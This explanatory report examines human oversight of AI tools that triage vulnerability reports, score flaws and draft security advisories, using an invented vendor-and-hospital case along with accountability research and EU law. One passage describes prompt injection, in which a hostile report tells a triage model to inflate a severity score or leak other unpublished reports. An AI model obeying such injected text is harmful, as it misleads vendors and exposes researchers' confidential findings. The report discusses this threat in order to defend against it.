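# Human oversight of AI-assisted vulnerability prioritisation, security advisories and customer communications

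## How vulnerabilities are handled and where AI tools now do the work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. Vulnerability handling means receiving reports of these flaws, deciding which are real and how serious they are, fixing them, and telling the people who run the product what to do. The vendor, which makes the product, has to fix the flaw, and the operator, which runs the product and may be a hospital, a bank or a town council, has to install the fix. People used to assess the reports and write the guidance themselves. Many teams now give part of this work to AI tools, often ones built on large language models. Human oversight means that people check, approve, correct or stop what those tools produce.

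A single case shows the steps. The company, the product and the people in it are invented.

### The vendor: is it real, and how bad is it?

Tarn Software sells TarnDrop, a server program for exchanging large files with people outside an organisation. Ines Kobler, an independent researcher, finds that she can download files from outside the shared folder without a password by altering a download link. She sends the steps to the security address on Tarn's website and adds that the flaw probably also lets an attacker run programs on the server.

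Her message goes to Tarn's product security team, or PSIRT (product security incident response team). This is the team at a vendor that receives vulnerability reports, gets the flaws fixed and publishes advisories. The usual reference for its work is FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020); FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of such teams. Four of the framework's six service areas follow a case from start to finish:

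1. **Intake and discovery.** The team takes in reports from outside, looks for flaws that nobody has reported, and watches for flaws in the third-party components inside its products.
2. **Triage and analysis.** It decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability, and reproduces the flaw.
3. **Remedy.** It plans the release, gets the fix made, and handles the incident if attackers are already at work.
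4. **Disclosure.** It notifies those who need to know, coordinates with other parties, and publishes.

The remaining two areas, relations with stakeholders and training, run alongside every case.

In everyday use, triage also includes deciding how serious a flaw is and who should deal with it. At Tarn, an engineer looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, then tries Kobler's steps on a test server. The server does hand over files, so the report is genuine, but the engineer cannot reproduce its claim that the server can be made to run a program.

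That claim matters for the severity score. Most vendors use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns an analyst's ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The ratings cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or a click from a user, and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone on the network can easily exploit TarnDrop's flaw, without an account or a click from a user. The flaw exposes files but doesn't let the attacker change anything or stop the server. Under CVSS version 3.1, it scores 7.5, which is "high". If Kobler had been right about running programs, the integrity and availability ratings would also have been higher, and the score would have been 9.8, which is "critical". Neither base score accounts for whether anyone is attacking TarnDrop or whether a particular customer has it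 connected to the internet.

Tarn's developers then write the fix. Companies differ in who their developers report to. In what FIRST calls the distributed model, a small core team coordinates and engineers in the product departments do the triage and repair, so the core team has no direct control over them. In the centralised model, the specialists work in one department, which suits a small company like Tarn but scales less well as the product range grows.

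### The vendor: what to publish, and when

Kobler keeps the details private while the developers work, a period called an embargo. This is part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of giving the vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing its details. If the two sides cannot agree, or several vendors share the flaw, a third party may step in as coordinator. In the United States, this is often the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor who doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timetable, whether or not a fix exists. Active attacks and the time customers need to test and install the patch can change the date. Some finders set their own deadlines. Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*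 that Google's research team Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

Tarn also needs a CVE record, a public entry that identifies one vulnerability worldwide by a unique number. The number, such as CVE-2026-1731, consists of the year and a serial number. The nonprofit MITRE manages the CVE Program and CISA oversees it, but more than 530 organisations may issue numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Each of these numbering authorities has its own scope, which for a vendor is normally its own products. Scality (2026), a storage-software company that became a numbering authority in July, says it validates a report, assigns the number, and publishes the record with the affected versions and the remedy when the fix comes out. Tarn is not a numbering authority, so it turns to an authority of last resort, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA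 Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* describes as a backup for flaws outside every other authority's scope. Depending on who does the work, some flaws get their record almost at once and others wait weeks or months, as the head of technology at one numbering authority complained in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

Customers read the security advisory, the vendor's public statement of what the flaw is, which versions it affects and what they should do. In its advisory, Tarn lists versions 4.0 to 4.6 as affected, tells customers to install 4.7, and suggests switching off public download links until they have done so. Only the vendor can decide how much technical detail will help defenders without giving attackers the method, whether the largest customers should hear a day early, and whether the fix is sound enough to announce.

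Attackers also read advisories, so publishing one makes patching urgent. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploit CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Eight weeks after Kobler's first message, Tarn publishes the fix, the advisory and the record on the same morning. By noon customers are writing in. One runs version 3.9 and asks if it is safe. Another asks whether the update can wait until the weekend. The support desk answers them with help from the product security team.

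### The operator: what to patch first, and what to leave

One of those customers is a county hospital, which uses TarnDrop 4.5 to exchange scans with other clinics. Its IT staff have to decide where this update goes in the queue of updates for everything the hospital runs. They did not choose the score or the date, and they cannot repair the code.

The hospital first checks whether it has the product, and where. Stephen Boyer of the security-ratings firm Bitsight said in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) that systems attackers are exploiting come first if he has them, and that he need not worry about them if he doesn't. The hospital finds two copies, one facing the internet and the other on a closed laboratory network.

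The CVSS score gives the staff a general idea of severity. Three other aids tell them more about their own position:

- **EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, gives an estimated probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next thirty days. FIRST publishes new values daily.
- **The KEV catalogue** (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) is CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. It contains a small part of all published flaws, since attackers use few of them, about one in 431 of this year's by Google's count.
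- **SSVC**, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. The operator answers a question at each branch: is anyone exploiting the flaw, how exposed is the system, can an attacker automate the attack, and what harm would follow? In the version for operators the possible endings are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate.

On the day of the advisory, TarnDrop's flaw is not in the KEV catalogue and its EPSS value is low. But the first server is open to the internet and holds patient scans, and Kobler has published a demonstration of the attack, so the hospital's answers lead to "out-of-cycle", which means patching before the monthly round of updates but not immediately. If attacks begin and CISA lists the flaw, that result changes. The staff choose to wait on the laboratory copy and may never patch it. Lindsey Cerkovnik,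 who runs vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference in August that security leaders must be ready to persuade their superiors that "not patching something, ever, is an option", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA itself had dropped fixed patching deadlines in June, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), and now puts exploited flaws and internet-facing machines first.

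Even an urgent update is tested before it goes onto the live server, because updates can break things. Microsoft traced an outage of Microsoft 365 on 12 and 13 November to a bug in a July update that had stayed hidden until load exceeded what the original tests had covered, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

### Where AI tools enter

People now use AI tools at nearly every step of this case, and first used them to search for flaws. Kobler and Tarn might each have used one. An AI research agent called Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw. Mozilla's engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing test equipment and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Vendors often use such tools on their own products.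 Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in a July update to its Chrome browser. The equivalent update a year earlier had fixed 11 flaws. The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as numbering authorities, so they can assign numbers to some of the flaws their models discover.

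The next use for AI tools was sorting and scoring reports, partly because AI has flooded vendors with weak ones. CISA is studying how to automate parts of its triage. Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive, proposed at a Linux Foundation conference that AI tools filter out duplicate and bogus reports and assess the severity of the rest, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026). Drafting is also a natural use for a language model. A model given the ticket, the code change and the list of versions can write a passable advisory for TarnDrop in seconds, then use it to answer the customer who runs version 3.9.

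Installations differ widely in what they allow the tool to do with its output. A tool that suggests gives a person a recommendation to use or ignore. A tool that drafts produces finished text or code, which is not used until a person sends it. A tool that acts takes the step itself. The table applies these categories to the TarnDrop case.

| Work | The tool suggests | The tool drafts | The tool acts |
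|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Points to a suspicious line of code | Writes a report on the flaw | Sends the report to Tarn |
| Sorting reports | Marks Kobler's report as a likely duplicate | Writes a reply asking her for more detail | Closes the report and tells her so |
| Scoring | Proposes 7.5, with reasons | Fills in the unpublished CVE record | Publishes the record with its score |
| Writing the advisory | Notices that version 4.3 is missing from the list | Writes the full text | Posts it on Tarn's website |
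| Answering customers | Shows the support desk the relevant paragraph | Writes an answer for the desk to send | Replies to the customer directly |
| Patching at the hospital | Moves TarnDrop up the queue | Prepares the change request | Installs version 4.7 overnight |

Most entries in the last column are external actions, meaning steps that people outside the team see or are affected by. The same software can appear in all three columns. In *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), the security-software company DefectDojo advertises Sensei, a tool that writes code fixes, with the offer "Approve every change, or let Sensei run on its own." The customer's choice between these settings determines whether Sensei only drafts fixes or also acts on them.

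### The growth in disclosures in 2026

Teams adopted these tools in a year when the number of published flaws roughly doubled. FIRST had forecast 59,427 CVE records for 2026 and raised the figure to about 66,000 in June, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). By mid-September the count had passed 67,000, and a CISA white paper gave a new forecast of 96,000. The security company VulnCheck's count had exceeded that forecast by 13 November, with 100,222 records since January, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

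Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose quickly, from 5,045 in January to more than 10,000 in July and 10,740 in August, according to *Google*, a news story for The Record (Greig, 2026). The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Google published on 30 September.

It is harder to tell how much of this growth comes from AI, because CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI tools. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's Glasswing, the best-known programme, accounts for only 442 records by VulnCheck's count, about half a percent of the year's total, and the rest come from many researchers and companies. Some of the growth also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and entering old flaws that had never had a record.

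The number of people handling vulnerabilities has not doubled. In August, Cerkovnik's team at CISA had 360 to 400 cases open at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said at the same round of conferences that vulnerabilities arrive at an AI pace while "we’re still creating and processing them at a human scale". Google Cloud, which sells security tools, has told its customers that manual triage will not keep up.

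Vendors face more of the extra work than operators do. The advice that came with FIRST's forecast in June was that teams maintaining code should prepare for about twice the work, while teams patching live systems could expect a steady load. For operators, that now looks somewhat optimistic. Help Net Security reported that by early December the number of CVE records was 114% above the total for 2025, and the number of patches in the software company Ivanti's catalogue was up 22%. A single update can fix dozens of flaws, so the hospital's queue is growing, but far more slowly than Tarn's.

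## Whether a named person should answer for the result

In a hypothetical version of the TarnDrop case, Tarn Software is short of staff and has bought a tool that sorts incoming reports. The tool compares Ines Kobler's report with older ones, marks it as a duplicate of a flaw that Tarn fixed last year, and drafts a polite refusal. Joel Adeyemi, an analyst six months into the job, has eighty drafts to clear that day, or about six minutes for each. He presses "approve" and the refusal goes out. Three weeks later, a criminal finds the same flaw and copies patient scans from the county hospital.

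A person approved the refusal, so Tarn can truthfully tell the hospital that its process includes human oversight, but this is unlikely to reassure the hospital much.

### Checking, stopping and answering

"Human oversight" covers at least three jobs. Checking means examining the tool's output and deciding for oneself whether it is right. For Kobler's report, that meant trying her steps on a test server, which takes longer than six minutes. Stopping means having the authority and technical means to prevent or undo an action. Adeyemi could refuse a single draft, but he could not switch off the tool or reduce the number of drafts. Answering means explaining the decision afterwards to the people it hurt, repairing what can still be repaired, and taking the consequences, which may include losing a job.

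Companies often give these jobs to different people. An engineer on night duty may be allowed to halt a faulty update without having examined it. An outside auditor may check a sample of old decisions and have no power over them. A chief executive answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. All of these arrangements can work. Problems arise when a company makes someone answer for a result without giving them the time to check it or the power to stop it, and Adeyemi is close to that position.

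An accountable person is the named individual who approves a decision or text and must answer for it afterwards. Someone can meet this definition without properly checking what they approve, and much of the disagreement about accountability comes from different assumptions about whether they do check.

### The case for an accountable person

The hospital will want to know why Tarn rejected a warning. A language model can generate an explanation, but it has nothing to lose and cannot compensate anybody. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies accidents in which people took the blame for machines, but still considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

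If nobody has the job of answering for a result, everyone can easily avoid it. Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 article Elish discusses, described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. So many people contribute to a system that each can point to the others. People accept bugs as a natural feature of software. They blame the computer. Companies claim ownership of their software but decline liability for it. The first barrier is present at Tarn, where one company trained the model, another built the sorting tool on it, a manager chose the settings and Adeyemi pressed the button. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, adds that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns may be able to predict what it will do, in which case neither had the control that would make blame fair. Naming an accountable person is meant to close this gap, since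 she accepts the duty to answer before anyone knows what will go wrong.

But naming someone responsible does not give them control over the tool. If nobody could have foreseen its mistake, the appointment only determines who is punished for it. The hospital also gains little from holding an employee personally responsible, because it bought its software from Tarn, which has the money and the insurance. This objection seems right about compensation but is weaker on explanation, because a company's reasons have to come from somebody in the company. If the tool closed the report and nobody considered the matter, Tarn can show the hospital a log but has no reason to give for the closure.

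People at Tarn also know things that are not recorded in the ticket. One engineer may remember that last year's fix covered only part of the problem. Another may know that Kobler's three previous reports were all correct. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the general version of this argument, which concerns judges, police officers and welfare officials. The argument is that fixed rules cannot adapt to a case their designers did not foresee, and that some decisions require someone to weigh conflicting aims.

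Tarn could write much of this context down, though. A model with access to the code and the whole ticket history might then have more of it than a first-year analyst. There is also evidence that people do not reliably use what they know once they have seen a tool's recommendation. Green's research review found that they tend to defer to the tool, and that they often make the result worse when they overrule it. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail before trial. Most of this work concerns risk scores in courts and other public services and may not apply well to engineers with a test server, but it suggests that Tarn should ask the engineer what she knows before she sees the tool's recommendation, since her signature at the end may add little.

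The third argument is that a person will not obey instructions hidden in a report, but a language model might. Anyone can send text to Tarn's security address, including people who want Tarn to make a mistake. The model receives the report and its own instructions as one stream of text, so a hostile sender can use the report to give it instructions, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The sender might tell the model to rate the flaw as critical, or to put details of other people's unpublished reports into its reply.

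However, people do fall for well-written false reports, and a reviewer who sees only the tool's summary may see exactly what the attacker wanted. A signature is therefore a poor defence against this threat unless the person signing reads the original report. Tarn would gain more by limiting what the tool can do, denying it access to other reports and to outgoing mail.

Finally, customers and researchers have to trust much of what the vendor tells them. The hospital cannot inspect TarnDrop's code, so it relies on the advisory. Kobler gives Tarn her findings and keeps them private for weeks, on the understanding that someone will read them. If a tool rejects her report without anyone reading it, she has less reason to wait next time and may publish straight away. If a named person is responsible for the decision, she has someone with whom she can dispute it.

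Tarn can hold a person accountable for an advisory without publishing their name. It can record internally who approved the advisory and give customers a contact who can reach that person, which also avoids giving attackers a list of staff to impersonate. A sceptic would say that customers already trust advisories that carry only a company's name, and that they care whether the list of affected versions is right. On this view, if a tool makes fewer mistakes than the staff, requiring people to write the list leaves customers worse off. That is a fair point about accuracy, but customers cannot verify a vendor's claim about its tool's error rate.

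### The case against

Attackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, so waiting two days for a manager to approve a text can use up half the time that customers have.

How much this matters depends on where the delay is. Tarn spent eight weeks on the fix and might need an hour to approve the advisory. It can name a deputy for nights and holidays and agree the wording in advance. Speed is a better argument for automation at the hospital, where a tool might disconnect an exposed server from the internet during an attack and a person could reconnect it an hour later. Tarn can correct an advisory after publishing it, but attackers who read the original will still know what it said.

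The number of reports is a harder problem. If a proper check takes an hour, Tarn needs at least ten analysts to check eighty reports a day. With one analyst, requiring a person to approve every decision leads to either a backlog or six-minute approvals. A backlog does harm too, because it delays the response to the next real report.

Defenders of accountability have two answers when a team says it has too few people. The first is that many reports are duplicates or plainly wrong, and the few that describe a way into a customer's server deserve most of the analysts' time. The second is that a manager set the budget for analysts and can answer for the shortage. Holding that manager accountable does not get the reports read any sooner, but it does put the question to someone who can hire.

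The people a tool would replace also disagree with one another. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a survey of 196 CVSS users, who differed over particular ratings even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had rated before. Of the evaluators, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful. So a signature under Tarn's score of 7.5 guarantees less than a customer might think, because another competent analyst, or the same analyst on another day, could have reached a different number.

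The survey does not show that a tool should decide instead, because a tool may consistently give the wrong score. The main issue in a disputed score is often a question of fact. For TarnDrop, it was whether an attacker could run programs. Tarn's engineer can explain what she tried, and Kobler can show her what she missed. The survey is a good reason to hold people to account for the reasons behind a score, and less strictly for the exact number.

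#### When approval becomes a formality

The objection with the largest literature is that approval can become a formality that mainly supplies someone to blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects the technology by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it.

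One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks even though the pipe where the trouble started kept clogging.

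In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

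Elish found a formal version of the same pattern in aviation. Under the American certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009, the failure counts as the pilot's. A software contract can have the same effect on Adeyemi. If the sorting tool's supplier requires Tarn to review all output, every wrong refusal that reaches a researcher is by definition a failure of review.

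Green reached a similar conclusion after examining 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that such policies give leaders a false sense of security about a poor tool, because someone is there to catch its mistakes, and then shift the blame to that person. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and disciplined the officers, though he and his colleagues had chosen to use the system and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

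To prevent rubber-stamping, some regulators have looked at how often people disagree with the tool. Green cites guidance from British and European data-protection authorities under which a decision may count as fully automated if the human agrees too often. He doubts this helps. If people usually overrule a tool for bad reasons, pressing them to do it more often adds mistakes, and a tool that needs constant correction should be improved or withdrawn.

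Both authors argue from cases they selected, and neither measures how often people blame the wrong person. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer. She points out that the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had time to find the cause before the public heard of it, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault themselves. Adeyemi has neither protection, because a theft of patient scans makes the news at once and Kobler's full report was on his screen.

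The best answer to these objections is that Tarn has picked the wrong person. Abolishing the role of accountable person would not help Adeyemi, because his name would still be the last one in the log. If the head of product security had agreed in writing to answer for every refusal the tool drafts, she would now be the one talking to the hospital. She would also have had a reason to ask beforehand how anyone checks a report in six minutes, and the power to change that limit. The crumple-zone argument is strong against making a powerless reviewer accountable, but much weaker against making someone accountable who has a budget and can turn the tool off.

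### What the law requires

The best-known legal rules on human oversight are in the EU's AI Act, but they do not cover most of the tools that Tarn and the hospital would use. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a tool's output without checking it as they would their own work), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the overseer personally answerable for the outcome.

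They apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these by use, and the entry closest to vulnerability work is critical infrastructure. It covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists two kinds of system as not high-risk: those that monitor a power grid's data traffic for intruders and those that manage trouble tickets for digital infrastructure. A tool that ranks a power company's unpatched flaws would very probably not be high-risk either.

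On the same page, the European Commission classes as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown. Because the recital is limited by the word "solely", a security tool that also did this work could fall outside it. Another entry in Annex III covers the management of workers, so a tool that assigns tickets according to how individual analysts behave, or rates their performance, needs a separate assessment.

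The second group is products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components, where the product needs a third-party safety assessment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exclusion of cybersecurity components in Recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, such a component may count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people's health or safety, or property. For example, an AI component built into an infusion pump to block suspicious commands could harm a patient by wrongly blocking a change of dose, so Articles 14 and 26 might apply. The hospital's tool for ranking updates differs because it is not part of any pump.

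The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without otherwise changing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments also confirm that a component used only for automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Some doubt remains about the boundaries. The European Commission published draft guidelines for consultation in May. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

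Article 4 applies to Tarn whatever the risk class of its tool. The version that the European Union adopted in July requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with them, considering what those staff already know and the context of use. For Tarn, a sensible reading is that somebody should teach Adeyemi which kinds of report the sorting tool gets wrong.

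The NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential and important organisations, places accountability with their management bodies. Under Article 20, member states must ensure that these bodies approve the measures for managing cybersecurity risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. The measures, listed in Article 21, include vulnerability handling and disclosure. Members of management bodies must also take training so that they can identify risks and judge how the organisation handles them.

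Under NIS2, a hospital board therefore answers for how the hospital decides what to patch, including any AI tool it uses to decide, but the board does not have to approve individual updates. The practical meaning of liability depends on national law, and Article 20 leaves in place national rules on the liability of public institutions, public servants and elected officials, which matters for a county hospital. Tarn may fall outside the directive because it sells a program that customers run themselves.

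The most prominent attempt in the United States to hold a security chief personally responsible ended without a ruling on whether he had done anything wrong. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued Timothy Brown and his employer, the software company SolarWinds, which had been compromised in the Sunburst attack of 2020. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed most of the claims but let narrow fraud claims proceed, including against Brown. Those claims concerned a statement on the company's website about its security practices.

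The SEC, SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy G. Brown, told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle. On 20 November they instead asked the court to dismiss the case, and the SEC gave up the right to bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency sought dismissal "in the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what had changed since the summer.

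The dismissal gives security chiefs only limited comfort, because no court cleared Brown and the 2024 ruling still shows that a judge may let a fraud claim proceed over a company's public description of its security. Tarn therefore has reason to be careful about who approves its public statements. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* also reported that industry leaders feared the case would discourage security chiefs from writing down the vulnerabilities they knew of. A head of product security who worries about being personally sued may record less than a later reviewer needs.

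### Alternatives to approving each item

Tarn can assign responsibility for refusals without having someone approve each one. It can make someone accountable for the rules the tool follows or for the whole system, or it can leave responsibility with the company and name no individual. The table shows how each arrangement would apply to the refusal that Kobler received.

| Someone answers for | What that person approves beforehand | What Tarn has to explain afterwards |
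|---|---|---|
| Each item | The refusal to Kobler | Why the analyst took her report for a duplicate |
| The rules | The conditions under which the tool may refuse a report | Why a genuine report met those conditions |
| The system | The choice of tool, the settings, the staffing and the checks | Why Tarn relied on the tool, given its known errors |
| Nothing (the company alone is responsible) | Nothing | Whether Tarn owes the hospital compensation |

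People can give a rule more attention than they can give each item. The head of product security might decide that the tool may refuse a report only if the report names the same file, function and affected version as a flaw that Tarn has already fixed. She can test this on several years of old reports before anyone relies on it. She also has to consider the yearly total of wrong refusals, which Adeyemi never sees. Tarn receives eighty reports a day, or about 20,000 in a working year, so if the rule wrongly refuses one in 500, forty researchers a year get a wrong answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the flaws are and how easily those researchers can get a second look, and she can decide both.

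Operators who use SSVC already work this way. Whoever approved the hospital's decision tree can answer for the updates it prioritises and those it defers.

A language model may misread a report and wrongly conclude that it meets a rule's condition, whereas a conventional program applies a written condition the same way each time. The person who approves the rule therefore has to either answer for how well the model follows it or have a conventional program do the matching. Rules also fail on cases nobody foresaw, so there must be a way to send reports that fit the rules badly to a person.

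Accountability for the system includes decisions that no rule covers, above all whether Tarn should use the tool at all. Green proposes a similar approach for governments, which he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it as the agency expects. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would continue to monitor how staff use the tool. He says the agency should not build the tool into people's decisions unless tests show that they can oversee it and that it improves those decisions.

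Tarn has no electorate, and a public review of its triage rules would also help anyone trying to get round them. It could still put the written case to its board, or let a large customer's auditors read it. The test is the part of the proposal that transfers most easily. Before buying the tool, Tarn could have given Adeyemi eighty drafts, ten of them wrong, and counted how many of the ten he caught in a day. A manager who had seen the result could not later claim to be surprised. The weakness of this arrangement is that an average error rate does not explain a particular case, and Kobler wants to know what was wrong with her report.

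Holding only the company responsible has advantages. The company can pay damages, no junior employee becomes a scapegoat, and nobody has a personal reason to leave problems out of the record. But the problem of many hands remains within the company, because each employee can assume that someone else is watching the tool. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on individual employees, and it may have little effect on the company too, since software licences often limit the vendor's liability.

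These arrangements work better together than alone, and the main thing to settle is who answers for what. When a decision comes up eighty times a day and a researcher can appeal it, it makes sense to hold someone accountable for the rule and check a sample of the results. Having a person approve each item is worth the effort when there are few items and Tarn cannot undo the step, as with publishing an advisory that tells attackers where to look.

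At Tarn, this would make the company answerable to the hospital for the stolen scans. The head of product security would answer to the board and to Kobler for a rule that let the tool reject a genuine report, and for a workload that left six minutes to catch the mistake. Adeyemi would answer only for whether he read the report and whether he recorded that he had not tried to reproduce the flaw.

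## Assigning each decision to a person or a tool

Tarn can make different people responsible for a rule and for a single refusal, so it has to settle what its sorting tool may do for each decision. It can list the decisions, rate each one on five questions, and then choose one of four arrangements between person and tool for each. The county hospital can use the same procedure for its updates.

### Listing the decisions

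It is better to list decisions from a finished case than from a process chart, writing down each point at which the case could have gone differently. Process charts name activities, and one activity can include several decisions. At Tarn, "triage" covers merging a report into an open case, refusing it, and calling an engineer at night, and mistakes in these have very different effects. The list should include decisions to do nothing, such as leaving the laboratory server unpatched, which are easy to forget because they leave little trace in the ticket system.

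A tool can also do more of the work in some parts of a decision than in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

To list the TarnDrop versions that Kobler's flaw affects, a program can collect every release from the archive, and a tool can run her attack against each one and record which ones expose files. An engineer then chooses what goes on the list, because she knows that one large customer runs a special build that was never in the archive. A program can publish the list automatically at nine the next morning.

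The three researchers wanted designers to judge automation mainly by how it affects the people who work with it, including their workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill. The tool's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. The five questions below mostly cover those secondary criteria, so once Tarn has divided the work, it should also check how the division affects its staff. For example, an analyst who never compares reports herself may lose the ability to recognise a wrong match.

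Jamieson and Skraaning, two other human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how operators act in complex systems. For example, Joel Adeyemi formally made the choice when he approved the refusal, but the tool had gathered and analysed everything he had time to look at, so little of the choice was left to him. The model is useful for breaking a decision into parts, but not for predicting how well a person will do the part left to them.

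### Five questions

1. Can someone undo it? This depends on undoing the effect, and on somebody noticing in time. Tarn can reopen a closed report in seconds, but by then Kobler may have published her attack. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar set of criteria for security work and considers reversibility the most important, because it turns an error into a cost.

2. Who outside the team feels it? A wrong version list affects every customer. A wrong position in an internal queue affects nobody outside at first. The answer should include people who never write to Tarn, such as the hospital's patients.

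3. Can someone check the output against evidence? Good evidence comes from something that works independently of the tool, such as a test server, a log or an archive of releases.

4. Does it need knowledge the tool lacks? Someone may have promised Kobler a date on the telephone. To find such gaps, Tarn can give the tool's material to a colleague who doesn't know the case and note what she has to ask. If staff then add the answers to the ticket, the rating may change.

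5. How long can it wait? Ghanem compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. If an advisory is due next week and checking the versions takes an afternoon, there is enough time. If attackers are already copying files and a review takes an hour, there isn't. The operator then has to choose between letting a tool act within limits set beforehand and not automating the step. Operators may face this choice more often: in December, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, as Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported.

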